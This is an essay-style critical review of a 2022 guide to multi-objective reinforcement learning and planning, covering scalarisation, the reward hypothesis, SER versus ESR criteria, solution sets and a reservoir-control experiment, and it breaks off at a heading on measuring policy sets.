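# "A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning" (Hayes et al., 2022)

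## What the guide is and why it argues against a single reward

*A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (2022), by Hayes, Rădulescu and 16 colleagues, is a 59-page article on building software agents that have conflicting goals. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward; in planning, a program computes good behaviour from an existing model of the world. Most research in both fields gives the agent a single number to maximise. Hayes and colleagues think this often goes wrong when there are several goals, and they set out a procedure for keeping the goals separate.

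The journal *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* published the guide open access on 13 April 2022. Conor Hayes, of the National University of Ireland Galway, and Roxana Rădulescu, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, contributed equally. The guide is for researchers who already know single-objective methods and for practitioners facing a problem with several objectives. For the theory, it refers readers to a more technical survey, *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013). Three of the survey's four authors, Diederik Roijers, Peter Vamplew and Richard Dazeley, also worked on the guide. It reuses much of the survey's framework and adds design steps, a worked example and a notebook of code.

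### The basic ideas, on a reservoir

A recurring example in the guide is a lake with a dam and a hydroelectric plant. The operator wants to generate energy, supply water to the farms downstream and prevent floods. Storing water through the winter helps the farms in summer but raises the risk of flooding, so the operator cannot get the best result on every goal at once.

At each time step the lake is in some *state*, which might include its water level and the time of year. The operator, who is the agent here, takes an *action* by choosing how far to open the gates. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. After each action the lake moves to a new state, partly by chance because of the weather, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that measures how good the step was. The *return* is the total reward over a run, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$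 below 1 for every step of delay.

In a *multi-objective Markov decision process*, or MOMDP, each step brings a list of rewards, one per objective, and the return is a list of totals. The *value vector* of a policy is its average return:

$$V^\pi = E\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{k+1} \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

This model differs from the ordinary single-objective one only in the length of $r$, but that difference means that values order policies only partially. Suppose, leaving floods aside, that policy A yields (10, 1) for energy and irrigation, policy B (5, 5) and policy C (1, 10). A fourth policy worth (4, 4) is worse than B on both objectives, so we can discard it. But we can't rank A, B and C from their values alone, because in any pair, each policy is better on one objective.

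Choosing a policy requires a *utility function*, which turns the list into one number that measures how good the result is for the user. Applying this function is called *scalarisation*. Linear scalarisation is a weighted sum. With weight $w$ on energy and $1-w$ on irrigation, A scores $1+9w$, C scores $10-9w$ and B always scores 5. The better of A and C never scores below 5.5, so B never wins, whatever the weights. If the operator instead judges a policy by whichever objective does worse, which is a non-linear utility, B scores 5 and A and C score 1 each, so B is best.

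### The objections to tuning one reward

Hayes and colleagues criticise a familiar workflow. An engineer sets a large penalty for floods, a positive reward for the power produced in each step and a negative reward for each step in which the farms go short of water, then adds these into a single reward. The engineer trains the agent, looks at what it does, and keeps changing the numbers and retraining until the behaviour is acceptable.

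They call this a semi-blind search. The engineer tries a handful of scalarisations and stops at the first acceptable policy, which may be arbitrarily far from the best one. They are right that this search guarantees little, because settling for "good enough" puts no bound on what the engineer has missed. But the argument gives no reason to think the loss is usually large. It is also a stronger objection to haphazard tuning than to scalar rewards. An engineer who tried a fine grid of weights and kept every resulting policy would avoid most of the problem, but would still miss B.

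The engineer also has to guess how the weights will affect the outcome, since outcomes need not change in proportion to them. Doubling the reward for power, for instance, may not double the power. In the toy example, C remains the best policy as the weight on energy rises from 0.10 to 0.49. At 0.51, A becomes the best policy, with ten times the energy and a tenth of the irrigation of C. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the workflow leaves engineers to make a decision that belongs to someone else, in this case a government. It can be shown that engineers make the decision, but the claim that they shouldn't is a judgement about responsibility, though one that is hard to dispute when the stakes are high.

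There is also a practical reason to keep objectives separate. Roijers and colleagues point out that weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than choosing between actual alternatives. In their example, a new train line would block a beautiful view, and the planner may be unable to quantify that loss. Engineers still have to decide what counts as an objective, though. In one of the guide's examples, the designers of a traffic controller treat pollution as a single quantity until a map of the results shows high levels around a school.

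A single reward also makes an agent's decisions harder to explain. Suppose a household robot smashes a vase and its owner asks why it didn't swerve. An agent trained on one number could report that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451, but the owner would learn very little from that. An agent with separate objectives could report that swerving would have cut the chance of breaking the vase to practically zero but raised the chance of running into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner could then work out whether the robot overestimated the risk to the dog or estimated it correctly but was too cautious about a small risk of a harmless bump.

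This shows that nobody can recover the terms of a sum from its total. But the remedy may be simpler than Hayes and colleagues suggest. A designer can train the agent on the sum while keeping a separate value estimate for each term, which would give the owner the same two figures. Those figures are probabilities only if the designer set the rewards up that way, for instance with one penalty point for the first collision and no discounting. So this is a good reason to record objectives separately, but a weaker one to optimise them separately.

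The objection that some preferences do not fit an additive reward is stronger. An operator who cares about whichever objective scores worse wants B, and no weighted sum will select it. The engineer also cannot give the operator's non-linear utility to a standard algorithm, because standard algorithms require the value of a run to be the sum of its step-by-step rewards. Linear scalarisation provably fails here, but how many real users have such preferences is an empirical question. Hayes and colleagues allow that the loss may not matter much in some domains. They argue the point most strongly for ethical and fairness concerns.

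Finally, people change their minds. An agent that has learned a set of policies can then switch to another one, while an agent with a single reward needs retraining. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a public transport system that pays for its pollution in tradable credits. The price of credits changes constantly and making a new plan every day may be infeasible, so the operator computes a set of policies once and chooses among them based on the current price. This works as long as the change involves only objectives the agent was trained on. The advantage also depends on retraining taking a lot of time or resources, and would be small for an agent that trains in minutes on a simulator.

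The published article adds an argument that is missing from the preprint Hayes and colleagues posted in March 2021. Trying out reward functions uses computing time and experience, which research papers typically don't count. If they are counted, a multi-objective method may use less overall, especially since it can reuse work done on one policy when it looks for the next. If computing the whole set takes as much as $m$ ordinary training runs, the method saves effort once the engineer would have needed more than $m$ attempts. Hayes and colleagues give no figure for either quantity. Roijers and colleagues had said that computing a set is more demanding than computing one policy, but this is compatible with a saving over repeated attempts. The saving is a plausible hypothesis, and a log of discarded reward functions would help test it. The three-page summary by Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues,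 *A Brief Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), includes all five objections but not this argument.

### One comparison: the wet clutch

Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference by comparing two studies of the same machine, a wet clutch. It connects two shafts through plates that run in oil, which a piston presses together. The controller should engage the clutch quickly and smoothly, with little loss of torque. Gagliolo, Van Vaerenbergh and colleagues note in *Policy search reinforcement learning for automatic wet clutch engagement* that sensors along the whole stroke are often impossible or too expensive to fit, so the system gets little feedback and detects motion only at certain positions.

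In the earlier study, *Improving wet clutch engagement with reinforcement learning* (Van Vaerenbergh, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2012), the agent first learned a control signal on an approximate model that simulated part of the engagement. The signal was open-loop, meaning that it isn't corrected by feedback while it runs. The team then transferred it to the real clutch, where the agent improved it under a different reward based on observed torque loss. According to the guide, a single discounted reward implicitly covered both speed and smoothness, and the results were acceptable.

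A year later, in *On the Behaviour of Scalarization Methods*, Brys, Van Moffaert and colleagues (2013) returned to the clutch and tried several scalarisation techniques. They examined the approximate Pareto front each technique could reach, meaning the policies for which no other policy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. They also used a simple search algorithm over the techniques' parameters to find further trade-offs. According to Hayes and colleagues, some of the resulting policies are better than those from 2012.

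This is weak support. The guide doesn't report the size of the improvement, and the abstract by Brys and colleagues describes a comparison among scalarisation techniques, with no mention of beating the earlier controller. More importantly, every technique they compared turns the objectives into one number and then runs a single-objective method. The two studies therefore support a systematic search over scalarisations in place of one hand-made reward. That bears out the complaint about semi-blind tuning but doesn't show that an agent has to learn from vectors.

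The clutch example gives some support to the hidden-cost argument. *Learning strategies for wet clutch control* compared strategies on a test bench and found that all of them eventually achieved good engagement, but that model-free methods, including reinforcement learning, converged too slowly to use outside offline calibration. Discarding a reward function on such a machine therefore wastes a slow training run.

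### Is one reward enough?

The workflow rests on Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of one reward signal. According to Roijers and colleagues, the hypothesis allows for problems with several objectives but implies that we can always convert them in two steps. We first choose a scalarisation function, then build a single-objective problem whose ordinary additive return equals the scalarised value. They argue that multi-objective methods are needed because one step or the other is sometimes impossible, infeasible or undesirable.

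In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further in "Reward is enough", proposing that intelligence can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They wrote that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regarded multi-objective learning as a special case, and thought a solution to the general problem would cover such cases.

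Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in July 2022 with *Scalar reward is not enough*, published in the same journal as the guide. Nine of its twelve authors, including Hayes and Rădulescu, had also written the guide. They concede that an agent could acquire knowledge or learn to imitate from a scalar reward alone. But they argue that vector rewards are more general, since a single reward is just a vector of length one. They also point to animals, which balance hunger, thirst, pain and social bonds, although no one has found a single signal that governs them all.

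Neither of those two points settles much. The fact that the vector formally includes the scalar doesn't answer the reward hypothesis, which is the claim that the longer vector reduces to one number. The biological evidence is compatible with a scalar reward that depends on the animal's condition. A reward function can assign a higher value to food when the animal is hungry, provided hunger is part of the state. Their best point is about *lexicographic* preferences, which rank objectives in strict order. Vamplew and colleagues say no scalar value can represent the preference of an operator who compares flood risk first and considers energy only to break ties.

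Abel and colleagues, including Precup and Singh, proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, cannot express some tasks. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that choose a different action in each state. Whether an action is good therefore depends on what the agent does in the other state, which a Markov reward cannot reflect.

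Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what has to hold. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is the sequence of everything the agent observes and does. A single Markov reward can represent that preference if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any two options, the user prefers one or is indifferent.
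- *Transitivity*: preferences do not run in circles.
- *Independence*: mixing two options with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which the user prefers.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

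The first four conditions are the ones von Neumann and Morgenstern gave for expected utility. They already guarantee a single utility for each complete history. The fifth lets us break that utility into steps, so that the utility of a step $t$ followed by a history $h$ is $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$.

Preferences can fail these axioms in very different ways. Suppose the farms need a fixed amount of water each year and anything beyond it is worthless to them. If they get a lot in January, more water in June is worth less, so the fifth axiom fails. An additive reward works again if the agent can see the running total, but Roijers and colleagues warn that enlarging the state in this way can make the problem intractable.

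Other preferences cannot be captured even by a reward that takes the agent's whole history into account. The operator who judges a policy's average results by the worse objective prefers B to A and B to C. But a coin toss between A and C is worth (5.5, 5.5) on average, so this operator prefers the coin toss to B, which violates independence. The lexicographic operator violates continuity, since no gamble with extra flood risk is as good as a safe policy, however much energy it brings. Bowling and colleagues find that both axioms can fail in constrained problems, in which the agent maximises one reward while keeping the average of another above a limit.

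Bowling and colleagues present the four classical axioms as the typical account of rational preference, and note that vector rewards can express more, but only by violating at least one of the five axioms. Whether such preferences are mistakes seems to depend on the situation, which the axioms don't specify. The coin toss looks sensible if the operator runs the dam for decades and cares about the long-run average, with some years good for energy and others for farming, but reckless if one dry summer would ruin the farms.

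Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, take a similarly relaxed view of the formal results. They restate both theorems and say that the assumptions connecting rewards to preferences are choices, and that other versions are possible. In their terms a reward is syntax, and a number such as 7, or the robot owner's 3.451, means nothing until we know which preference it stands for.

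Even where all five axioms hold, the theorem addresses only one of the guide's objections, that some preferences do not fit a single reward. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for constructing the reward, but it starts from a preference that already ranks every option, and a government that has never compared a flood with a failed harvest does not have that ranking.

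## Choosing what to compute: preferences, policy types and solution sets

A user who can't rank every option in advance usually knows something about their preferences, if only that more energy is never worse than less. Hayes and colleagues build their procedure on such partial knowledge. Early research on multiple objectives mostly took what they call an axiomatic approach, which assumes that the Pareto front is always the right thing to compute. They prefer the *utility-based approach* of Roijers and colleagues, which involves finding out what the user might want and which policies would be acceptable, then computing only the policies that could turn out to be best. They prefer it mainly because it can save computation, since the Pareto front can be very large and an algorithm may spend much of its time on policies that this user would never choose.

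The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect all available information about the user's utility function.
2. Decide which types of policy to allow, for example whether the agent may act at random.
3. Derive from this the set of policies to compute.
4. Choose or design an algorithm that computes that set.
5. If the set contains several policies, design a way for the user to select one.

Steps 1 and 2 can run in parallel, but the other steps depend on them. If every objective is a quantity of some good that the user trades on an open market, the utility function will typically be linear, with the prices as weights, and a small solution set is enough. If steps 1 and 2 provide no useful information, the answer to step 3 is the Pareto front. Step 5 is easy when the user can read a short list of value vectors. For long lists, Hayes and colleagues mention software that learns the user's preferences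 from comparisons the user makes, and they consider how to display results with many objectives an open problem.

### Six scenarios

Roijers and colleagues described three situations that call for multi-objective methods, and the guide adds three more.

| Scenario | What happens | Origin | Policies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown utility function | The function becomes explicit only after training, for instance when market prices come in | 2013 survey | Several |
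| Decision support | The user never writes the function down, and picks from a list of results | 2013 survey | Several |
| Known utility function | The user can state the function before training | 2013 survey | One |
| Interactive decision support | The agent asks about the user's preferences while it learns | 2022 guide | One |
| Dynamic utility function | Preferences change over time, as when a new government takes over military purchasing | 2022 guide | Several |
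| Review and adjust | The user picks a policy, reviews it, and may pick again or revise the objectives | 2022 guide | Several |

Only the last column matters for step 3. The other differences affect how the user selects a policy and how often. Hayes and colleagues call the unknown-utility and decision-support scenarios almost identical, since they differ only in whether anyone ever makes the utility function explicit.

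### The solution sets

Policy $\pi'$ *Pareto-dominates* policy $\pi$ if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one:

$$V^{\pi'} \succ_P V^{\pi} \iff (\forall i: V_i^{\pi'} \ge V_i^{\pi}) \wedge (\exists i: V_i^{\pi'} > V_i^{\pi})$$

With $\Pi$ for the set of policies that the user allows, the Pareto front is then

$$PF(\Pi) = \{\pi \in \Pi \mid \nexists \pi' \in \Pi : V^{\pi'} \succ_P V^{\pi}\}$$

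A *coverage set* contains a best policy for every utility function $u$ under consideration:

$$\forall u\ \exists \pi \in CS\ \forall \pi' \in \Pi : u(V^{\pi}) \ge u(V^{\pi'})$$

In a *Pareto coverage set*, $u$ ranges over all monotonically increasing functions, meaning those that never fall when an objective improves. One policy for each value vector on the Pareto front is enough. In a *convex coverage set*, $u$ ranges only over weighted sums, with positive weights $w$ that add up to 1:

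$$\forall w\ \exists \pi \in CCS\ \forall \pi' \in \Pi : w^{\top} V^{\pi} \ge w^{\top} V^{\pi'}$$

The following example is not from the guide. Four deterministic policies give the same result on every run: A gives (10, 0), B (4, 4), C (0, 10) and D (3, 3). B dominates D, and no policy dominates A, B or C, so the Pareto front is {A, B, C}. As in the reservoir example, the balanced policy B is not optimal under any weighted sum. With weights that sum to 1, B always scores 4, while the better of A and C scores at least 5. The convex coverage set is therefore {A, C}. For a user whose utility is the smaller of the two entries, B scores 4, D scores 3, and A and C score 0, so the convex coverage set omits the best policy for that user.

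(The smaller entry doesn't always rise when one objective improves, so it fits the guide's formula for a monotonically increasing function but not the stricter wording beside it. Adding a hundredth of the sum of the entries would fix this without changing any of the rankings here.)

### Which policies to allow

With a linear utility function, step 2 hardly matters because the problem reduces to an ordinary single-objective one. Such a problem always has a best policy that is deterministic and stationary, meaning that it never randomises and depends only on the current state.

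When the utility function is non-linear, however, allowing policies to look at more than the current state can improve the results on every objective. Imagine a task with a single state, where one action gives (1, 0), another gives (0, 1) and a third gives (0.3, 0.3). A deterministic stationary policy has to repeat the same action forever. An agent that alternates between the first two actions averages about (0.5, 0.5) per step if there is little discounting, which is better on both objectives than always taking the third.

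Randomising can achieve a similar balance, but users may not accept it. Hayes and colleagues expect that patients would object to a random choice of medicines. They also rule out any random policy that might drain the reservoir onto the town, however good its other outcomes. The reservoir example seems to me to count more against judging policies by their average outcomes than against randomness, since a deterministic policy with the same risk of flooding from the weather would be just as bad.

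In plain words, the guide's taxonomy, which is an updated version of the one in the survey, comes to this:

| Utility function | May the agent randomise? | If the user needs one policy | If the user needs several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Makes no difference | One deterministic stationary policy | A convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies |
| Any monotonically increasing function | No | One deterministic policy, possibly non-stationary | A Pareto coverage set of deterministic policies, including non-stationary ones |
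| Any monotonically increasing function | Yes | One mixture of two or more deterministic stationary policies | A convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies, to be mixed as needed |

The bottom right entry is the most useful in practice, because a convex coverage set is usually much easier to compute than a Pareto coverage set. In the example, an agent that tosses a fair coin before each run and then follows A or C averages (5, 5), which dominates B. With a biased coin, the agent can reach any average on the line between A and C. No mixture of the four policies does better, so {A, C} appears to be enough for everyone.

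### Average results and single results

Whether it really is enough depends on when we apply the utility function. Under *scalarised expected returns* (SER), we average the results over many runs and then apply the function. Under *expected scalarised returns* (ESR), we apply it to the result of each run and then average:

$$\text{SER: } u\!\left(E\!\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i r_i \,\middle|\, \pi, s_0\right]\right) \qquad \text{ESR: } E\!\left[u\!\left(\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i r_i\right) \middle|\, \pi, s_0\right]$$

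For a linear function the two are equal. For the user who looks at the smaller entry, they are not:

| Choice | Average result | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| C | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| Coin toss between A and C | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

Every run of the coin toss ends with nothing on one of the objectives, so the coin toss is worthless under ESR and B is still the best choice. The same is true if the coin is biased. If the agent follows A with probability $p$ and C otherwise, its expected utility is $p\,E[u(A)] + (1-p)\,E[u(C)]$, which can't be higher than the larger of $E[u(A)]$ and $E[u(C)]$. Choosing between policies at random before a run never helps an ESR user, so a policy such as B has to be in the solution set from the start.

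The claim that a convex coverage set suffices once randomising is allowed therefore holds for SER but not always for ESR. The guide's definitions all use value vectors, which are averages, and the taxonomy is correct under those definitions. But it has no column for the choice between SER and ESR, even though that choice is part of step 1. Someone who chose ESR and then used the bottom right entry would compute {A, C} and leave out B.

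Hayes and colleagues illustrate the choice with a commuter and a patient. If the commuter's employer is flexible, early days make up for late ones and SER is appropriate. If the employer fines each late arrival, every journey has to go well, so ESR is appropriate. ESR also suits the patient, who will probably go through the treatment only once and cares about that outcome. Elsewhere, they suggest as a rule of thumb that SER fits a policy the user will run many times and ESR one that will run only once or a few times. This rule is unreliable because the choice depends on whether good runs can make up for bad ones. The commuter travels every working day under both employers, but SER is appropriate only under the flexible one.

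The two criteria can also disagree for users who like extremes. In the doctoral thesis *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning & Planning for the Expected Scalarised Returns*, Hayes (2022) considers a user with utility $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and two lotteries. The first gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability. The second gives (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1. Under SER the first lottery scores higher, 18 to 12.02, but under ESR the second does, 19.4 to 19.

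### Why past rewards matter

Standard reinforcement learning relies on the *Bellman equation*, which splits the value of a state into the next reward and the discounted value of whatever state follows. This works because rewards add up. Whatever the agent has already collected adds the same amount to each of its options, so it can ignore the past. With a non-linear utility function it can't. If $R_t^-$ is the discounted total of the rewards before time $t$, then in general

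$$\max_\pi E\!\left[u\!\left(R_t^- + \sum_{i=t}^{\infty}\gamma^i r_i\right)\middle|\,\pi, s_t\right] \ne u(R_t^-) + \max_\pi E\!\left[u\!\left(\sum_{i=t}^{\infty}\gamma^i r_i\right)\middle|\,\pi, s_t\right]$$

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives a small example. The first step of a run yields (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability. The agent then chooses between the same two rewards, and its utility is again the smaller entry of the total. After (4, 0) it should choose (0, 4), which brings the total to (4, 4) and the utility to 4. But the right-hand side of the formula is 0 whichever action it chooses, because the smaller entry of each individual reward is 0. An agent that sees only the current state picks the wrong action half the time and averages 2 instead of 4.

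The usual remedy, as with the farms' yearly water needs, is to add the running total to the state. The agent can then learn a different action for each total, but the *augmented state* $(s_t, R_t^-)$ makes the state space much larger.

Vamplew and Foale point out that the agent still needs its rewards after deployment, even when it has stopped learning, to keep the running total up to date. They say the literature had overlooked this drawback, which an ordinary agent with a fixed policy doesn't have. It matters most for robots. Researchers have used thermal cameras, motion-capture sensors and accelerometers solely to measure the reward while training robots to fold clothes, open doors and handle fluids. An engineer can normally remove such equipment after training, but not if the policy depends on past rewards. A dam operator would presumably meter power and water anyway, so would need little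 extra equipment. There is also no problem if the same state always comes with the same running total, as in a fully deterministic environment.

Where rewards will be missing, Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict them from the observed transitions. This suits SER, since earlier work had already used expected rewards in the augmented state. It is riskier for ESR because, in the example, the model would predict (2, 2) for the first step, an average that never occurs, and the agent would again have to guess. If a certain (3, 3) were also available, the agent should take that instead. Vamplew and Foale therefore advise using the model's predictions during training as well, so that the agent learns a policy suited to the information it will have.

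That advice works in their example, but I don't think it works in general. Suppose the run ends after the gamble between (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the alternative is a guaranteed (1, 1). An agent trained on predicted rewards would value the gamble at 2 and take it, although every run would actually be worth 0. It would be safer to hide the true rewards from the policy but still use them to score each run during training. Vamplew and Foale hint at this when they compare the problem to research on agents that have privileged information only during training.

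### Solution sets for ESR

The guide describes the ESR criterion as badly understudied and states that no one had yet defined a coverage set for it. That second claim was out of date by the time the guide appeared in the journal, because Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021) had proposed one ten months earlier in a preprint, *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*. Hayes developed it further in the thesis.

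Under ESR, we can't compare policies by their average results when the utility function is unknown, because we need the utility of each possible result before we can average. We therefore compare the whole distributions of results. Let $F_\pi(v)$ be the probability that a run of $\pi$ ends with a result no higher than $v$ on every objective. Policy $\pi$ *ESR-dominates* $\pi'$ if $F_\pi(v) \le F_{\pi'}(v)$ for every $v$, with a strict inequality for at least one $v$. The *ESR set* contains the policies that no other policy ESR-dominates.

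In the four-policy example this gives {A, B, C}. B stays in the set even if we allow the coin toss, because half the runs of the coin toss end at (10, 0) and B never scores that low on the second objective. The difference also appears in Space Traders, a benchmark with nine policies. Hayes, Roijers and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning for the Expected Scalarised Returns*, found that its ESR set contains one policy that the Pareto front leaves out.

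In *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Röpke, Hayes and colleagues (2023) argued that the ESR set implicitly treats the objectives as independent. They proposed a stricter test, which discards a policy only if the policy dominating it also has a strictly better distribution on at least one objective taken alone. The remaining policies form the *distributional undominated set*, which always contains the Pareto front. A smaller *convex* version also drops any policy that a mixture of others dominates.

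These sets get big. On randomly generated problems with 15 states, four actions and seven time steps, the full set averaged 639 policies, even though the algorithm merged similar ones to limit its size. About 53% belonged to the convex version and only 3.4% to the Pareto front. Computing the set took 17 hours on average. A user can't read through several hundred distributions, so for ESR, step 5 may well be the hard part of the guide's procedure.

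There is a more serious limitation. Hayes presents ESR dominance as valid for every monotonically increasing utility function, but the proof for two objectives assumes in addition that

$$\frac{\partial^2 u(x_1, x_2)}{\partial x_1 \partial x_2} \le 0$$

This means an extra unit of one objective is worth no more when the user has a lot of the other than when they have little. Röpke and colleagues state this condition explicitly and call such users *multivariate risk-averse*. Users who want balance are the opposite, because extra water is worth most to them when they also have plenty of energy.

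Both methods can discard a policy that a user would prefer. Suppose policy X gives (11, 0) or (0, 11) and policy Y gives (0, 0) or (10, 10), in both cases with equal probability. X dominates Y under both tests, so both methods discard Y. But for the user whose utility is the smaller entry, X is always worth 0 and Y is worth 5 on average. Röpke and colleagues motivate their work with a patient whose utility is a treatment's efficacy multiplied by its comfort, which also fails the condition. In their example, the patient compares an even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1), with expected utility 0, to a certain (0.45, 0.45), with utility 0.2025. Their set keeps the second treatment, but their theorem doesn't guarantee this.

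I think this work has only partly filled the gap. It gives solution sets for one class of ESR users, which excludes many of the people who care about fairness or balance, and those people are the main reason for studying non-linear utility. Covering them too would require an even stricter test for discarding policies, and so an even larger solution set.

### More than one timescale

SER and ESR may also not cover every case. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) add a third criterion in the workshop paper *It's a matter of timescale*. It applies the utility function to the reward at every step and then sums the results, $E[\sum_t \gamma^t u(r_t)]$. They argue that one problem can involve all three criteria. For example, a toxic substance can harm a worker through a high dose in one day, the total over a month, or the average over years.

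The simulation had three employees share three tasks of different toxicity over 30 days. The agent trained for ESR rotated the tasks and kept everyone near the monthly threshold, though exposure sometimes exceeded the daily one. The agent trained for SER protected the two more experienced employees and sacrificed the third. The agent trained on daily utility mostly kept people on the tasks that suited their skill. The agent trained on the product of all three utilities sacrificed the third employee even more than the SER agent did.

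I wouldn't put much weight on these differences. The monthly utility function gives each employee a score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 at the threshold, so three people near the threshold score about 1.5 in total. Giving the least experienced employee the most toxic task every day lets the other two score nearly 1 each, which is better under ESR as well. The ESR agent seems not to have found the best policy for its own criterion, and the contrast with SER may come from the different learning algorithms.

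The argument doesn't depend on the simulation. Mertens and colleagues also mention radiotherapy, where doctors spread the dose over many sessions to spare the surrounding organs but need the total to be high enough to kill the tumour. Doctors can't tell from the total alone whether the organs were safe. A designer could handle this case within ESR by making the damage done in each session a separate objective, but only after noticing in step 1 that the patient cares about both that damage and the total dose.

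## Computing and judging the policies: the reservoir example and the evaluation measures

Step 4 is to find an algorithm that computes the set of policies the designer is looking for. When the user needs only one policy, a *single-policy* algorithm is enough. The simplest extends Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state. The agent stores a list of values for each action instead of one number, and applies the utility function to pick an action. With a non-linear utility function, this method runs into the problem of past rewards. *Policy-search* methods avoid the Bellman equation by adjusting the policy's parameters directly, so they can apply any utility function to the total rewards at the end of a run.

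To find several policies, the designer needs a *multi-policy* algorithm. *Outer-loop* methods run a single-objective solver repeatedly, with a different utility function each time, and collect the results. *Inner-loop* methods change the solver itself so that one training process produces many policies. Pareto Q-learning, for example, stores several non-dominated lists of values for each state and action in a table, which limits it to small problems. Other inner-loop methods train one neural network that takes the user's weights for the objectives as an extra input.

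An outer loop resembles the reward tuning that Hayes and colleagues criticise, as they acknowledge in a footnote, but it builds a whole set of policies for the user to choose from. The amount of computation it needs depends on how it picks the weights, since a naive search may learn the same policy many times. Adaptive methods such as *optimistic linear support* use the results so far to pick the next weights. With the earlier policies A (10, 0), B (4, 4) and C (0, 10), two runs that each put all the weight on one objective find A and C. These policies tie at 5 when the weights are equal, which is where an undiscovered policy could improve on them most. A third run with equal weights finds nothing better, so {A, C} is complete for users with linear utility functions and the search can stop.

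### The reservoir experiment

The dam in the guide's worked example is much simpler than the one in its introduction. The state is a single number, the amount of water in the reservoir, and the action is the amount to release. The two objectives are to avoid flooding upstream and to meet the demand for water downstream. They conflict because, on average, less water flows in than people need. Both returns are negative because the rewards are penalties.

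Hayes and colleagues assume only that the operator's utility function is monotonically increasing, and they don't allow random policies. They therefore look for the Pareto coverage set of deterministic non-stationary policies.

They use an inner-loop algorithm called *multi-objective natural evolution strategies*, or MONES. Each policy is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons. For each weight in the network, MONES stores a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation, and drawing one value from every curve gives a complete policy. The aim is to shape the curves so that different draws land on different parts of the Pareto front. Each iteration has three steps:

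1. Draw 50 policies, run each one 10 times and average its returns.
2. Score every policy.
3. Adjust the means and standard deviations to improve the scores, using the *natural gradient*, which judges the size of an adjustment by how much it changes the distribution of policies.

The score is the sum of a rank and a *crowding distance*. MONES gives rank 0 to the policies that no other policy in the batch dominates, sets them aside, gives −1 to those that are non-dominated among the rest, and so on. If the batch were A, B, C and D (3, 3), only D would get −1. The crowding distance runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for a policy whose results are far from those of its neighbours in the same rank. The sum rewards both quality and variety, but one can offset the other, so a dominated policy in an empty region can score about as well as a non-dominated policy in a crowded one.

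Training lasted 30 iterations, or 15,000 runs of the dam. In the final batch, 11 of the 50 policies were non-dominated, and Hayes and colleagues describe 48 of the 50 as reasonably close to the frontier. They had only an approximation of the true Pareto front, so these counts show that the batch was consistent, but not that it was close to optimal.

For comparison, Hayes and colleagues ran NES, the single-objective version of the algorithm, in an outer loop. They drew 30 pairs of weights at random and trained NES once for each pair, with the other settings unchanged. Most of the results were near (−1.0, −10.7), where the first number is for flooding and the second for water demand. The results of 30 new policies drawn from the trained MONES were more spread out. They conclude that MONES finds a more diverse set of policies with far less interaction with the environment.

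The saving is large, since 30 NES trainings at the same settings take 450,000 runs. But drawing linear weights at random is about the weakest outer-loop method available, and the guide describes better ones that choose weights adaptively or reuse earlier training. NES is also a policy-search method, so it could have optimised non-linear utility functions. With linear ones, it will miss policies like B.

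The cluster doesn't show that NES failed, either. Suppose a dam had a policy worth (9, 9) as well as A and C. That policy would be best for every weight between 0.1 and 0.9, so about 24 of 30 random draws would lead to it, and the cluster would be the right answer for linear users. To check for this, we would need the utility that users get from each method's policies, but Hayes and colleagues calculate that only for MONES and compare the two methods on a plot. They also trained MONES only once, on one small problem, so the result could partly be luck.

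It is also doubtful whether the policies were non-stationary, as the stated target requires. A feedforward network has no memory, so its policy can be non-stationary only if its inputs include something besides the current state, such as the date or the rewards so far. The guide doesn't specify the inputs. *A Toolkit for Reliable Benchmarking and Research in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Felten, Alegre et al., 2023) describes a public version of the reservoir task in which the agent sees only the water level. The Farama Foundation's *Water-Reservoir* page credits the code for that version to Mathieu Reymond, who co-wrote the guide. If the guide's network had the same single input, all its policies were stationary, and MONES could not have found one that, for instance, releases extra water to make up for an earlier shortage.

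The choice of SER also has a weak basis. Hayes and colleagues named no criterion for this example in the preprint. In the published version, they justify SER by noting that the policy runs every day. But SER averages over whole runs, and in the public version of the task a day is only a single step, because each action sets the release for one day. Frequent use also doesn't justify SER by itself, as the commuter example showed.

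### Measuring a set of policies

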